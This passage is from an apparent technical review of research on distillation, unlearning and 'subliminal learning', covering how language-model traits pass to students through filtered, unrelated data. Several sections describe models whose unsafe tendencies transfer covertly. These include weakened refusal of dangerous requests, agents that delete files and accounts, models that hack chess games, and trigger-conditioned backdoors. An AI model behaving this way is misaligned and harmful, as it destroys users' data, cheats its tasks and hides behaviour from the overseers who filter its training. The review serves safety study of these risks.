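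Lee's arithmetic results give some evidence against Roger's description of RMU. If RMU added noise only to multiplication and division, Lee's small model would have kept its ability to add and subtract, but RMU badly damaged that ability. This does not show that Foote is right, because RMU may have done general damage that left traces of multiplication in place, as suggested by how quickly that teacher's student relearned. Other unlearning methods could behave differently, as Foote noted, and Roger said he singled out RMU because he understood its effects better.

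An experiment could settle most of the dispute. Researchers would train a model, apply unlearning to a copy, and distill each into a student, starting both students from the same random weights. Both students would read the same filtered text, so they would differ only in their teachers' outputs on it. If the unlearned teacher's student relearned the forget domain more slowly, unlearning would be doing more than filtering. If both relearned it at the same speed, Roger would be right about that method. The forget domain would have to overlap with the rest of the text, as trees do in children's stories, because filtering already works for Korean. An oracle would serve as the baseline.

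Roger left open whether training on noise protects a student better than skipping the harmful text. A third student could test this if it were trained on the unfiltered text, with noise as the target wherever the classifier flagged harm and the original teacher's probabilities everywhere else.

Researchers could also compare the two teachers directly, without training any students, but the average KL divergence that Roger mentioned would be a poor measure. Suppose the sentence about Oslo accounts for one token in a million. Unlearning could then cut Bergen's probability from 30% to 0.01%, and the average divergence between the teachers would be only about 0.000002 per token. A better measure would be how much probability each teacher gives to words from the forget domain where those words could plausibly come next.

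## Traits that pass through unrelated data

In the data center example, inspecting the soft label would have revealed "Bergen" in second place, but some transfer leaves no such sign. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) reported in *Subliminal Learning* that a language model can pick up another model's traits by training on lists of numbers that the other model wrote.

### The owl experiment

Cloud and colleagues made the teacher by giving an ordinary language model a system prompt (a standing instruction that precedes the conversation) that told it to love owls. They asked the teacher to continue lists of numbers and discarded every reply that contained anything except numbers in a strict format. They then fine-tuned the original model on the remaining lists, without the owl instruction, and asked this student about its favourite animal.

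The student preferred owls much more often than before. Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), a summary of the version *Nature* published in April 2026, reports that with OpenAI's GPT-4.1, students named their teacher's favourite animal or tree over 60% of the time, compared with 12% for students of a teacher with no favourite. Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, repeated the experiment with cats and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open chat model from Alibaba. The original model chose cats in 3.1% of its answers and a student trained on an ordinary teacher's numbers chose them in 2.9%, so fine-tuning on numbers doesn't by itself create a preference for cats. A student trained on the cat-loving teacher's numbers chose cats in 91.1% of its answers.

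Cloud and colleagues got similar results when the teacher wrote code or step-by-step reasoning. They also tested a misaligned teacher, which tended to give harmful answers after fine-tuning on insecure code. A student trained on this teacher's number lists became misaligned even after they removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. A student trained only on the teacher's correct and harmless reasoning about mathematics problems also gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions, while students of aligned teachers did not.

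The filters might have missed some references to the traits. To check, Cloud and colleagues read many examples, asked language models to classify the data, and put examples in a model's prompt to see whether it could pick up the trait by reading them. None of these methods reliably detected the traits.

Stronger evidence is that numbers from a teacher based on GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, passed on the trait to a student based on the same model but not to one based on Qwen2.5. The trait also mostly failed to pass between different OpenAI models. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o were an exception, probably because OpenAI trained both from the same checkpoint (a saved copy of a model's weights). If the lists had contained an ordinary association between owls and certain numbers, any capable model should have been able to learn it.

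A preference for owls is simple and harmless, and Cloud and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how more complex traits would behave. In *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) tested a trait that matters more for safety. They altered the activations of two chat models so that the models refused fewer dangerous requests, had the altered models answer up to 1,000 harmless questions, and fine-tuned copies of the original models on the answers. The table gives the share of 100 dangerous prompts that each model answered unsafely.

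| Model | Teacher, strongest setting | Student | Control student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92% | 60% | 6% |
| Llama-2-7B | 97% | 33% | 2% |

The Llama student picked up almost nothing from weaker settings, even when its teacher answered 45% of the prompts unsafely. König and colleagues removed only garbled answers to the harmless questions. The rest were ordinary prose, so a careful reader might have noticed a difference in tone. Because the students already had the knowledge, they learned only to refuse less often.

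### The theorem

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps explain why the base model matters. With a squared loss, the proof takes only a few lines. The teacher and the student start from the same weights $\theta_0$, and training on some task moves the teacher by a small step $\Delta\theta_T$. Let $f(x;\theta)$ be a model's outputs on an input $x$, which may have nothing to do with the task. Let $J$ be the Jacobian, the table of how much each output changes when each weight changes slightly, measured at $\theta_0$. For a small step, the teacher's new outputs are

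$$f(x;\,\theta_0+\Delta\theta_T) \;\approx\; f(x;\,\theta_0) + J\,\Delta\theta_T$$

The student minimizes half the squared distance between its outputs and the teacher's. At the start, its outputs fall short of the teacher's by $J\Delta\theta_T$, so the gradient of its loss is $-J^\top J\,\Delta\theta_T$. One step of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ moves the student by

$$\Delta\theta_S = \eta\, J^\top J\,\Delta\theta_T$$

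The inner product of the two steps, which is positive when they point in broadly the same direction, is then

$$\Delta\theta_T \cdot \Delta\theta_S = \eta\,\lVert J\,\Delta\theta_T\rVert^2 \;\ge\; 0$$

A squared length can't be negative, so the student's step never points away from the teacher's, whatever the input $x$. If the teacher's step came from gradient descent on its own task, the student's step also reduces the loss on that task or leaves it unchanged.

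For example, suppose a model has two weights, $u$ and $v$, and answers a question about animals with $u+v$ and one about numbers with $2u+v$. The teacher trains on the animal question, which raises both weights by 0.1 and therefore its number answer by 0.3. A student with the same starting weights trains to match the number answer at a learning rate of 0.1. This raises $u$ by 0.06 and $v$ by 0.03, so its answer to the animal question rises by 0.09, although it has never trained on that question.

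The number answer doesn't have to resemble the animal answer. If the number answer were $v-3u$, the teacher's training would lower it by 0.2. To match the teacher, the student would raise $u$ by 0.06 and lower $v$ by 0.02, and its animal answer would still rise by 0.04.

The guarantee no longer holds if the two models compute the number answer differently. Suppose the teacher uses $2u+v$ and the student uses $v-3u$. Training the student to match the teacher's rise of 0.3 changes its weights by −0.09 and 0.03, and its animal answer falls by 0.06. In a real network, the starting weights determine how each output depends on each weight, so teachers and students with different starting weights have different Jacobians. The student's step is then $\eta J_S^\top J_T\,\Delta\theta_T$, which can point in any direction relative to the teacher's.

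The proof assumes that the two models start from the same weights, that both steps are small enough for the linear approximation, and that the student uses plain gradient descent. The same derivation works with soft labels at temperature 1 in place of the squared loss. It then gives $\eta$ times the variance of the teacher's logit changes across the vocabulary, weighted by the student's probabilities, which can't be negative either. The inner product is zero if the teacher's training did not change its outputs on $x$, as would happen if the number answer were $u-v$. The theorem doesn't give the size of the effect.

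The owl experiment breaks most of these assumptions. The student takes many steps, usually with Adam, an optimizer that rescales the update to each weight separately, so the student's step can point in a different direction from the teacher's. When a system prompt creates the trait, the teacher's weights don't change, although Cloud and colleagues also used fine-tuned teachers. Training on sampled tokens is a smaller problem because, averaged over many draws, their gradient equals the soft label's. Apart from the effects of filtering, sampling only adds noise.

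The theorem also shows how transfer can depend on the student's starting weights even when those weights contain nothing about the trait. Let $Y$ be the teacher's favourite animal. The base model's weights contain no information about $Y$, because the researchers chose the animal later, and other models can learn little about $Y$ from the numbers. But the weights and the numbers together can identify the animal, like a key and an encrypted message. The earlier bound counts this information towards the starting-weights term.

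### Digits from meaningless outputs

Cloud and colleagues also tested subliminal learning on a small digit classifier. Their student was trained without any digit images and copied only teacher outputs that didn't represent digits, whereas Hinton's student learned to recognize 3s from soft labels on other digits.

In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) repeated the experiment with 100 random starting points. Their network had thirteen outputs, ten for the digits and three with no meaning. The teacher trained on digit images using only the ten digit outputs, so the other three changed only because they shared the network's inner layers. The student started from the teacher's original random weights and learned to match the teacher's three meaningless outputs on images of random noise. After about 300 updates, the students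 recognized 55% of the test digits on average, with individual runs ranging from 26% to 76%, compared with about 10% for guessing.

Li and colleagues ran a similar experiment with a smaller network and varied the conditions.

| Student | Accuracy on digits |
|---|---|
| Same starting weights as the teacher | 75.2% |
| Different starting weights | 9.5% |
| Same starting weights, inner layers frozen | 8.4% |
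| Same starting weights, output layers frozen | 73.1% |
| No training | 8.4% |

The learning therefore happened in the inner layers, which the digit outputs and the meaningless outputs share. Going from one meaningless output to about ten improved the result sharply, and adding more helped little. The student also learned more from random noise than from real digit images. Li and colleagues think this is because noise activates more of the network's internal features, so the student's updates overlap more with what the teacher learned.

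The theorem covers only the first step and does not guarantee that later steps also point towards the teacher. Kitkana and Arora therefore compared two gradients throughout training: the one the student followed and the one that would have directly improved its digit recognition. The gradients agreed in direction on 78% of steps, but only slightly. Their average cosine similarity was 0.0075, or an angle of about 89.6 degrees.

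That tiny agreement was enough to teach the students the digits. When Kitkana and Arora removed the part of each update that pointed towards better digit recognition, accuracy fell to 10.1%, about chance. The students still matched the three meaningless outputs as well as before. A student can therefore copy these outputs without learning the digits, and it learns them only because gradient descent from the teacher's initial weights drifts slightly towards better digit recognition.

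Li and colleagues offer a theory of why the drift adds up. They divide each student update into a part that always helps with the teacher's task and disturbances from the changing weights and other training examples. If the disturbances average out over many steps, the helpful part accumulates. The updates they measured were noisy but consistently helpful, which fits the theory. However, they assume that the disturbances average out and do not prove it.

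### What the student learns from the numbers

The digit experiment doesn't show how lists of numbers lead a language model to talk about owls. Researchers have proposed several explanations. An early one, from Bau Lab's *It's Owl in the Numbers*, was that some number tokens are entangled with animal tokens, so raising the probability of one also raises the other. Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, give "owl" and "087" as an example and note that later experiments found transfer without such links.

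In *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning*, Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues (2026) traced the signal that passes a teacher's trait to its student to divergence tokens, the places where teachers with different preferences would write different tokens. For example, an owl-loving and a cat-loving teacher might continue a list of numbers in the same way until one writes 412 and the other 417. Divergence tokens make up only about 5–18% of the data, and excluding them from training mostly removed the transfer. This is convincing evidence about where the signal is, though it was always likely to be there, because a token that every teacher would write can't distinguish between them. It is still unclear why a student would connect 412 with owls.

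Blank, Bhatia and colleagues propose in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) that the student learns a steering vector, a fixed set of values that shifts a model's behaviour when added to its activations. They measured how the owl or cat instruction changes the teacher's activations on average, and how fine-tuning on the teacher's numbers changes the student's. The two changes pointed in similar directions, while the change in students trained on ordinary numbers had little similarity to the teacher's.

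They then tested whether the vector causes the transfer. Adding it to a teacher with no instruction produced numbers that passed on the trait. Removing it from a teacher with the instruction prevented nearly all the transfer. In the student, undoing the shift along the learned direction removed more than half of the new preference. The vectors also helped predict which animal preferences would transfer. In Qwen2.5, preferences for four animals, including frogs and giraffes, did not transfer, and adding those animals' vectors directly did not change the model's preferences either.

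This would also bring the prompted teacher closer to the theorem's assumptions. Adding a constant vector to a layer's output has the same effect as changing some of that layer's weights, so if the system prompt acts mainly as such a vector, the prompted teacher is close to a copy of the student with slightly different weights. It would also explain the failures between models, since each model represents an idea such as "cat" by a different direction. When Blank and colleagues added vectors from OLMo, an open model, to OLMo itself, it became worse at predicting text from Qwen that consisted of numbers.

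Hadley and Gultepe suggest that an instruction about owls changes the teacher's numbers through accidental, meaningless connections in its weights, and that a student with the same connections can link the changed numbers to owls. To test this, they added random noise to a model's weights and used the noisy copy as both teacher and student. The noise should have made meaningful associations harder to transfer, but the effect grew by a factor of 1.9 in Gemma and 1.3 in Llama. This supports their explanation, though they acknowledge it shows that transfer is sensitive to noise, not that noise drives transfer in ordinary models. They did not test a teacher and student with different noise, which would have shown whether the two had to share it.

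These explanations are partly compatible because they concern different stages. The signal could be in divergence tokens, arise from accidental structure in the shared weights, and produce a steering vector in the student. Li and colleagues' work with Qwen suggests that the signal is simple. Students that matched only two to five of the 3,584 numbers in a teacher's internal representation still chose cats 50–63% of the time.

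The clearest conflict concerns teachers that get their trait from a system prompt. Blank and colleagues found that students of these teachers learned a steering vector, but Hadley and Gultepe found this only for students of teachers whose activations they had altered directly. The difference could come partly from measurement, because Hadley and Gultepe compared students with a vector taken from questions about the animal, which may differ from the shift caused by an instruction to love the animal. But they also trained steering vectors directly on the prompted teachers' numbers, and these did not reliably produce the preference. This result is harder to reconcile with the steering-vector account, at least for the two models they used. Blank and colleagues acknowledge that the vector doesn't explain the whole effect even in Qwen.

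### Sensitivity to the training method

Most of these experiments fine-tune the student with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small correction to them. The rank limits how complex the correction can be. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that transfer was strongest at a middle rank that varied by animal (8 for cats and 64 for eagles in Qwen). Transfer disappeared when they trained all the weights. Blank and colleagues also found no transfer with full fine-tuning in three models.

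Transfer also depended on the system prompt. Nief and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher, using a system prompt that called the model ChatGPT. The student mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers under that prompt. Under Qwen's usual prompt it mentioned them in 0.9%, less than the original model's 8.9%, so a test using only the usual prompt would have missed the trait. Schrodi and colleagues found that paraphrasing the prompts or mixing data from several teachers mostly suppressed transfer.

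A failed transfer is weak evidence that a trait cannot transfer, because different teams get different results on similar models. Nief and colleagues saw no subliminal learning in Llama 3.1, but Hadley and Gultepe's Llama 3.1 students chose the teacher's preferred animal almost every time. Blank and colleagues concluded that subliminal learning in language models requires an adaptive optimizer such as Adam, but other groups got transfer with plain gradient descent after adjusting the learning rate. The failure of traits to transfer between different base models might also depend on the training settings.

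### Transfer between different models

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested this systematically on small base models, which have had no training as chatbots. The models came from two families whose developers published several versions of the same model. Pythia-160M, with 160 million parameters, has versions that saw their pretraining data in different orders. OLMo, with about one billion parameters, has versions trained on different collections of text. Tang and colleagues found that the published Pythia models labelled as having different starting weights had the same ones, so they trained two new models.

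Each teacher was fine-tuned to prefer an animal, and students were trained on its filtered number lists with many different settings. A run counted as a success only if the student gave the animal a higher probability than every control student did. The controls had trained on numbers from models with no preference.

| Teacher and student | Successful runs | Median rise among successful runs (percentage points) |
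|---|---|---|
| Pythia, same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| OLMo, same model | 86% | 9.6 |
| Same starting weights, different text | 37% | 2.1 |
| Different starting weights, same text | 48% | 3.4 |
| Different starting weights and text | 37% | 2.5 |
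| Different sizes of Pythia | 18% | 1.9 |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

Every condition showed some transfer. Among the Pythia pairs with different starting weights and data order, 5,010 runs succeeded, whereas chance would produce more than 586 successes only 5% of the time. So transfer does not strictly require the models to share starting weights, data order, text, size or architecture.

But transfer between different models was much weaker. The median rise for Pythia pairs that differed in starting weights and data order was 0.8 points, compared with 35.3 within one model. Even 0.8 overstates the typical effect, because it excludes the 81% of runs that did not beat every control. A few runs rose much more, one by 61 points. Many of the strongest Pythia results came from training students so long that they became worse at predicting ordinary text, which a developer would probably notice.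 The OLMo students lost little of this ability.

Tang and colleagues also showed that full fine-tuning with plain gradient descent can transfer a preference in Pythia-160M. This refutes the strongest version of Nief's claim, that the effect exists only because of LoRA. It does not show that full fine-tuning would transfer traits between larger chat models, where Nief and Blank found no such transfer.

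The frequency of each number seems to carry part of the signal. Tang and colleagues counted how often each number came first in a biased teacher's lists, then had the original model write lists and replaced its numbers with random draws at those frequencies. The new lists kept the teacher's most frequent numbers but lost their order and any relation to the prompt. They still produced 40–92% of the original transfer in Pythia, but only 5–36% in OLMo. Cloud and colleagues had found that shuffling the numbers across a teacher's lists sharply reduced transfer in GPT-4.1 nano, and concluded that the order mattered. Both results may hold for the models tested. Frequencies could also help explain transfer between different models, because a preference for certain numbers might have similar associations in two models trained on similar text.

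In tests with soft labels, Pythia-160M passed preferences to every larger Pythia model up to 2.8 billion parameters but acquired little from any of them. The strength of a teacher's visible preference also did not fully predict how much it would pass on. Tang and colleagues gave some teachers a preference by training them on invented documents. Teachers trained on documents with the preference at the start transferred much less of it than those trained on documents with it at the end, although both groups were about equally biased.

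### Soft labels and the teacher's top choices

In the soft-label tests, each student wrote its own continuations of ordinary documents and learned from the teacher's probabilities at every position. Tang and colleagues removed any text that mentioned the target animal or related words. Every student still gave the animal a higher probability than its control did, whether or not it shared starting weights, data order or pretraining text with its teacher. Students of the same model as their teacher had no consistent advantage in these tests. Preferences also passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs, including between Qwen2.5 and Qwen3.

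The likely reason is that, in the labels, the biased teacher put words related to its animal among its ten most likely tokens more than a hundred times as often as the original model did. This is the same kind of leak as "Bergen" in the label for the sentence about Oslo. It can happen even if the student and teacher started from different weights, as long as their vocabularies are compatible.

Tang and colleagues tested this by training students only on the teacher's $K$ most likely tokens at each position, as some developers do to save storage or compute. Behrens and Zdeborová had suggested that this practice might prevent memorized facts from leaking. In these tests it could strengthen the transfer, which peaked when $K$ was between 5 and 30, probably because the animal words were often among the teacher's most likely tokens. With $K = 10$, removing 43 tokens that spelled animal names from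 the training target sharply reduced the transfer. Almost none remained from Pythia-160M to the larger Pythia-410M, but some remained between copies of the same model, either through subliminal learning or through related words still in the labels.

The theorem shows that sharing starting weights is enough to push a student towards its teacher, at least for a small step. It does not show that other students are safe, although early failures of transfer between different base models made this seem likely. Tang's results still support choosing a student with different starting weights when training on hard labels from unrelated data, because the transfer was usually much weaker. They offer little support for doing so with soft labels, because the entries that the student copies include the animal's name.

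All of Tang's students had already had some pretraining, so the results apply only indirectly to students that start from random weights. A model taken after 2,000 of Pythia's 143,000 pretraining steps acquired almost nothing from the soft labels of later, more biased teachers, but one taken after 4,000 steps could acquire a preference. A randomly initialized student would probably begin with little ability to pick up such a trait and gain that ability during a long distillation run, while it is still training on the teacher's labels.

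## Whether skills and facts pass the same way

In the experiments with language models, unrelated data mostly passed on preferences and attitudes. The original model already knew what owls were, so the student only had to like them more. Hazardous knowledge is a harder case, because a student without it would have to learn something new.

After Cloud and colleagues published the owl results in 2025, one sceptic proposed training a teacher to recite an invented constant hundreds of digits long, then checking whether a student trained on its unrelated outputs could recite it too. The sceptic expected this to fail because unrelated outputs might reveal only roughly the direction in which fine-tuning had pushed the teacher. That could bring out behaviour the student already has but would be too imprecise to teach it anything new. A member of Cloud's team also thought that a long password would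 probably not pass to the student. The digit classifier had learned a new skill from random noise, but it was a tiny network and may be a poor guide to language models.

Nobody seems to have published the test with the constant. Researchers have since tried to pass on other things the student could not have known.

### A function that no text describes

In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) taught a language model to imitate a small neural network with random weights. The network takes four whole numbers between −50 and 50 and turns them into four other numbers, using two hidden layers and 420 weights. Because the weights are random, no text in the language model's pretraining data could have described the function. Before this training, the model answered in the right form, four whole numbers, in only 3 of 3,000 tests.

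The teacher, a copy of Alibaba's open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, was trained on 50,000 examples of the function. It then did two harmless tasks, extending 250,000 short lists of words and answering 10,000 general instructions. Dubiński and colleagues discarded every prompt and reply that contained a digit or a word from the prompt used to teach the function.

The student was a copy of the original model. It trained on the teacher's probabilities for the 32 most likely tokens at each position. The researchers filtered these soft labels too, removing digits, number words such as "seven", sign words such as "minus" and words from the task, then rescaling the remaining probabilities. The labels therefore had no entry that revealed the secret the way "Bergen" did in the data center example.

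The table gives each model's R² on 3,000 new inputs. R² is the share of the variation in the correct answers that a model's answers explain. A perfect model scores 1, and one that always gives the average correct answer scores 0.

| Model | R² | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Always the average answer | 0.00 | 5.46 |
| Best linear formula | 0.27 | 4.48 |
| Student trained on sampled tokens | 0.00 | 5.88 |
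| Student trained on soft labels | 0.38 | 3.73 |
| Teacher | 0.92 | 1.05 |

The linear formula predicts each output from a weighted sum of the four inputs. The student trained with soft labels predicted three of the four outputs more accurately than the formula, so it had learned part of the function's curved shape as well as its general slope. The student trained on sampled tokens learned to always answer with four whole numbers, but its numbers were no more accurate than a constant guess.

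The score of 0.38 is the best of three. Dubiński and colleagues repeated the experiment with two other random networks, and those students scored 0.21 and 0.25, slightly below the linear formulas' 0.27 and 0.26, so there is little evidence that they learned much beyond the general slope. But the linear formulas came from 50,000 correct examples, and the students saw none. Even the student that scored 0.21 had learned something about an arbitrary function, which it could only have got from its teacher's choice of ordinary words.

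### Whether a prompt or a vector could do the same

Blank and colleagues had proposed that subliminal learning passes on a steering vector. Such a vector, or a prompt, can easily produce a preference for owls. Dubiński and colleagues tested whether either could produce the new skill as easily.

Prompting did not work. Describing the network's exact architecture in the system prompt gave an average error of 12.30. Putting 128 worked examples in the prompt reduced the error to 5.59, still slightly worse than always giving the average answer.

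The researchers did better with a steering vector, which they trained directly on correct examples of the function and added at a single layer. It matched the student on ordinary inputs but did much worse on inputs unlike its training data.

| Inputs | Steering vector (R²) | Student (R²) | Teacher (R²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole numbers, as in training | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.92 |
| Numbers halfway between whole numbers | 0.11 | 0.29 | 0.70 |
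| Whole numbers written as English words | −0.13 | 0.16 | 0.49 |

The student therefore learned something broader than this vector captured. That counts against the simplest version of the steering-vector account, although vectors at several layers might have captured the rest. The vector's good score on ordinary inputs doesn't mean that the model already contained the function, because the vector has 2,048 values, enough to store what it learned about a network with 420 weights.

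### Strengthening a skill the student already has

Dubiński and colleagues tested a more ordinary skill, counting how often a letter occurs in a list of 11 to 13 English words. The original Qwen model got 27.3% right, and a teacher trained on 39,600 examples got 97.6%. The teacher then answered general instructions, and the researchers removed any that mentioned spelling or counting letters. A student trained on 11,000 of these answers got 44.1%.

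The control student, trained with the same settings on the original model's answers to the same prompts, scored 26.6%, so the extra training alone did not help. When LoRA changed only the attention layers (the parts of the network that pass information between tokens) in both teacher and student, the teacher scored 95.2% and the student 59.8%. The best system prompt reached 29.8%, and a steering vector reached 48.8%. On lists where the letter occurred 11 to 15 times, more often than in any of the teacher's training examples, the better student got 11.1% right and the steering vector got none right.

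Training on sampled tokens worked for these students, although it had failed completely with the random network. This is probably because the model could already count letters, though unreliably, so the student only had to improve that skill. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable*, found a similar effect in mathematics. Their teacher trained on GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, and then wrote lists of numbers. Students trained on these lists improved on GSM8K and on the harder MATH benchmark, and they improved more with more lists. Shuffling the numbers weakened the effect. These students, too, could already do some mathematics.

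Letter counting did not pass to a different base model. Nemotron-3-Nano-30B-A3B, an open model from Nvidia, scored 9.8% before training, 9.5% after training on the Qwen teacher's answers and 9.3% after training on the original Qwen's answers. The test used every count from 0 to 10 equally often, so always giving the same number would score about 9%. Nemotron could learn the task, since direct training on letter counting raised its score to 80.9%. But it started with no visible skill to strengthen, whereas Qwen started well above chance. The transfer could have failed because of the different base model, the missing skill or both.

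### Facts

A fact may be harder to pass on than a skill. Learning to count letters changes how a model handles thousands of inputs, while learning one date need only change its answers to a few questions and may affect its other outputs less. This is a guess, because the experiments on facts are much weaker than those on skills.

Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test in *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*. They trained teachers on GPQA, a benchmark of graduate-level science questions, including the questions later used as the test. The teachers then wrote lists of numbers, and four students each trained on 3,000 of these lists. The students' average score rose from 26.3% to 29.4%.

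Most of that gain may not come from the teacher's training on GPQA. For one student, Mansurov and colleagues also tested number lists from a teacher that had never trained on the benchmark, and these raised the score from 26.3% to 28.3%. Lists from the GPQA teacher raised it to 29.8%. The test has 198 questions, so the difference is three questions from a single training run, which could easily be chance. When the teachers answered general-knowledge questions instead of writing numbers, the gap was ten questions. That is more convincing, but ordinary prose can also convey a teacher's knowledge openly.

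A second benchmark gave a clearer result for a skill. The researchers trained the teacher on one set of grade-school science questions (ARC-Challenge) and tested students on another. The smallest student scored 56.3% after training on that teacher's number lists and 47.4% after training on an ordinary teacher's. Since the test questions were new, the student may have become better at answering multiple-choice questions without learning any science.

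Behrens and Zdeborová's student models recovered memorized items, but from soft labels on other items of the same kind. No published experiment seems to show that a language model can pass an arbitrary fact to a student through filtered, unrelated text.

### Unsafe tendencies in agents

*Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (Dang, Xie and Younis, 2026) describes student models that learned a tendency rather than a skill. The researchers trained a teacher agent, which carries out tasks by calling software tools, to delete files and accounts whenever it could. The teacher then planned harmless tasks such as reading files and writing reports, and a filter discarded every plan that mentioned deletion or anything like it. The researchers trained the students on the remaining plans, then gave them 100 ambiguous tasks, such as handling an account with unusual activity,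 where they could delete something or choose a milder action.

With Llama 3.1 8B as both teacher and student, students of the destructive teacher chose a destructive action first in 35.5% of trials, compared with 1.2% for the original model. Part of the increase came from distillation itself. Students of a teacher trained on random harmless tasks reached 16.4%, probably because they had learned to act immediately. When the agents could investigate before acting, the rate fell to 5.1% for those students and 24.9% for students of the destructive teacher. Results varied widely between students, and the 35.5% is an average of three that scored 59.8%, 8.8% and 37.8%.

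Dang and colleagues raise the possibility that the filtering itself passed on information. The filter removed between 39% and 84% of the destructive teacher's plans, so which tasks survived could reveal something about the teacher even if every remaining plan looked harmless. But heavy filtering isn't necessary for the effect, because larger models lost few plans and still passed on the destructive tendency. A second check, in which another language model looked for any hint of deletion, removed one plan out of 1,200 and did not reduce the transfer.

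Dubiński and colleagues found a similar effect with cheating at chess. Their teacher, steered towards hacking the game, wrote 100,000 lists of numbers. Students trained on these with soft labels tried to hack in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model and at most 7.3% for students of teachers without the tendency. All these models already knew how to delete files or overwrite a chessboard, so training only made the students more willing to cheat this way.

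### Behaviour that depends on a trigger

A backdoor is a behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a trigger. It resembles suppressed knowledge in that the model behaves normally on all other inputs.

Dubiński and colleagues trained teachers based on Qwen3.5-9B to answer in French if the prompt mentioned a woman's name and in English otherwise. The teachers then wrote lists of numbers, and students trained on soft labels restricted to the 29 tokens that such lists can contain. The students answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with a female name, compared with 95.5% for the teachers, and never on prompts with a male name or no name. They also answered in French on 20.2% of prompts with female names that the teachers had not been trained on. The students had learned the condition as well as the behaviour, from data that contained no names or French.

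The design favoured transfer. The researchers kept only the half of the lists that were most typical of the teacher, whereas a cautious developer would discard that half. They also restricted LoRA to the attention layers. When they applied LoRA to all layers at the same rank, students answered in French at most 1% of the time.

Dang and colleagues also tried a backdoor, training a teacher to delete things only after a trigger phrase. Its students did not inherit this behavior. But the teacher was unreliable, choosing a destructive action in 18%, 35% and 64% of triggered trials across three runs, which the researchers say may explain the failure. The students also trained on a few hundred plans at most, compared with about 90,000 lists in the French experiment.

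Mansurov and colleagues compared hard and soft labels on a third backdoor. Their teachers refused nearly every request that contained a trigger. Students trained on sampled tokens refused such requests no more often than the original models did. After training on soft labels for answers to general-knowledge questions, one student refused 85.5% of requests with a trigger. The strongest trigger consisted of common words such as "name" and "many", which also occur in ordinary questions, so the teacher's soft labels on those questions may have included some probability of refusing, which would be an ordinary leak through related text. When students were trained on soft labels for number lists, none refused more than 35% of requests with a trigger.

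### Hard and soft labels

The table collects the cases where researchers tried both kinds of label.

| What the student could learn | Training data | Hard labels | Soft labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random network's function (R²) | Filtered word lists and answers | 0.00 | 0.38 |
| French after a female name | Number lists | 8.5% | 23.5% |
| Refusal after a trigger (Gemma-4B) | General-knowledge answers | 1.5% | 85.5% |
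| GPQA score, average of four students | Number lists | 29.4% | 28.2% |

Sampled tokens carry the same signal as soft labels on average, but with much more noise. Suppose learning the random function raised the teacher's probability of writing "river" at some point in a word list from 1.0% to 1.1%. A soft label gives the 1.1% exactly, but someone who saw only sampled words would need about 40,000 draws before the difference exceeded two standard errors. A large shift, such as the habit of answering with four numbers, is easy to detect from samples, but the details of a function may not be.

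If noise is the obstacle, more data should help, and in the French experiment it did. The students trained on soft labels needed about 90,000 lists, while the student trained on sampled tokens first answered in French after about 3.4 million of its 4.5 million lists. The comparison isn't exact because the two kinds of student had different teachers and different adapters. Tang and colleagues found that soft labels on a few hundred distinct texts, used repeatedly, passed on about 90% as much of a preference as soft labels on 20,000 texts.

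Sampled tokens failed with the random network, but this is weak evidence that hard labels are safe, because Dubiński and colleagues did not test a much larger set of word lists. They describe their results as proof that complex traits can pass this way, and make no claim about how often it happens in practice. Every student fell short of its teacher, and the researchers do not know why transfer was strong in some settings and weak in others. Companies use soft labels for distillation, but they seldom restrict training to attention layers. They also use larger and more varied data, which could strengthen the effect.

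### From visible skills to suppressed ones

Every teacher in these experiments showed its skill or behaviour when prompted for it or given its trigger, and none had gone through unlearning. Any conclusion about suppressed knowledge is therefore an inference, and it depends on where the student's starting weights come from.

The theorem about subliminal learning doesn't cover a student that starts from random weights. Nobody has tried to pass the random function to such a student through word lists. Trying this would probably fail, as it did for the digit classifier with different starting weights. But such a student normally trains on far more than word lists, including text close to the forget domain, where a badly suppressed teacher can still leak. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, students of well-suppressed teachers relearned the subject slowly, which suggests that little passed to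 them by any means.

Suppose a developer unlearns virology in one copy of a model and uses it to teach a second copy of the original, which still holds the knowledge. The two models differ only by the unlearning. If the step is small, the theorem predicts that the student will move in broadly the same direction as the teacher, towards suppression, even when it trains on unrelated text.

Some evidence supports transfer in this direction. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) reports that a well-behaved teacher could correct a misaligned student, even on the kind of data that had made the student misaligned. But a student that learns to suppress its knowledge of virology still has that knowledge in its weights. Similarly, Lee and colleagues trained a student to copy a model that didn't know Korean, and the student later relearned Korean quickly.

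**A student copied from an ancestor that lacked the knowledge.** In this case the teacher started as a copy of the ancestor, learned the skill and then had it suppressed, while the student starts from the ancestor itself. Let $\ell$ be the change in the teacher's weights from learning and $s$ the change from suppression. For small steps, the student moves by $\eta J^\top J(\ell+s)$, where $J$ again gives the effect of each weight on the outputs for the distillation text. The inner product of this step with the learning step is

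$$\eta\left(\lVert J\ell\rVert^2 + J\ell\cdot Js\right)$$

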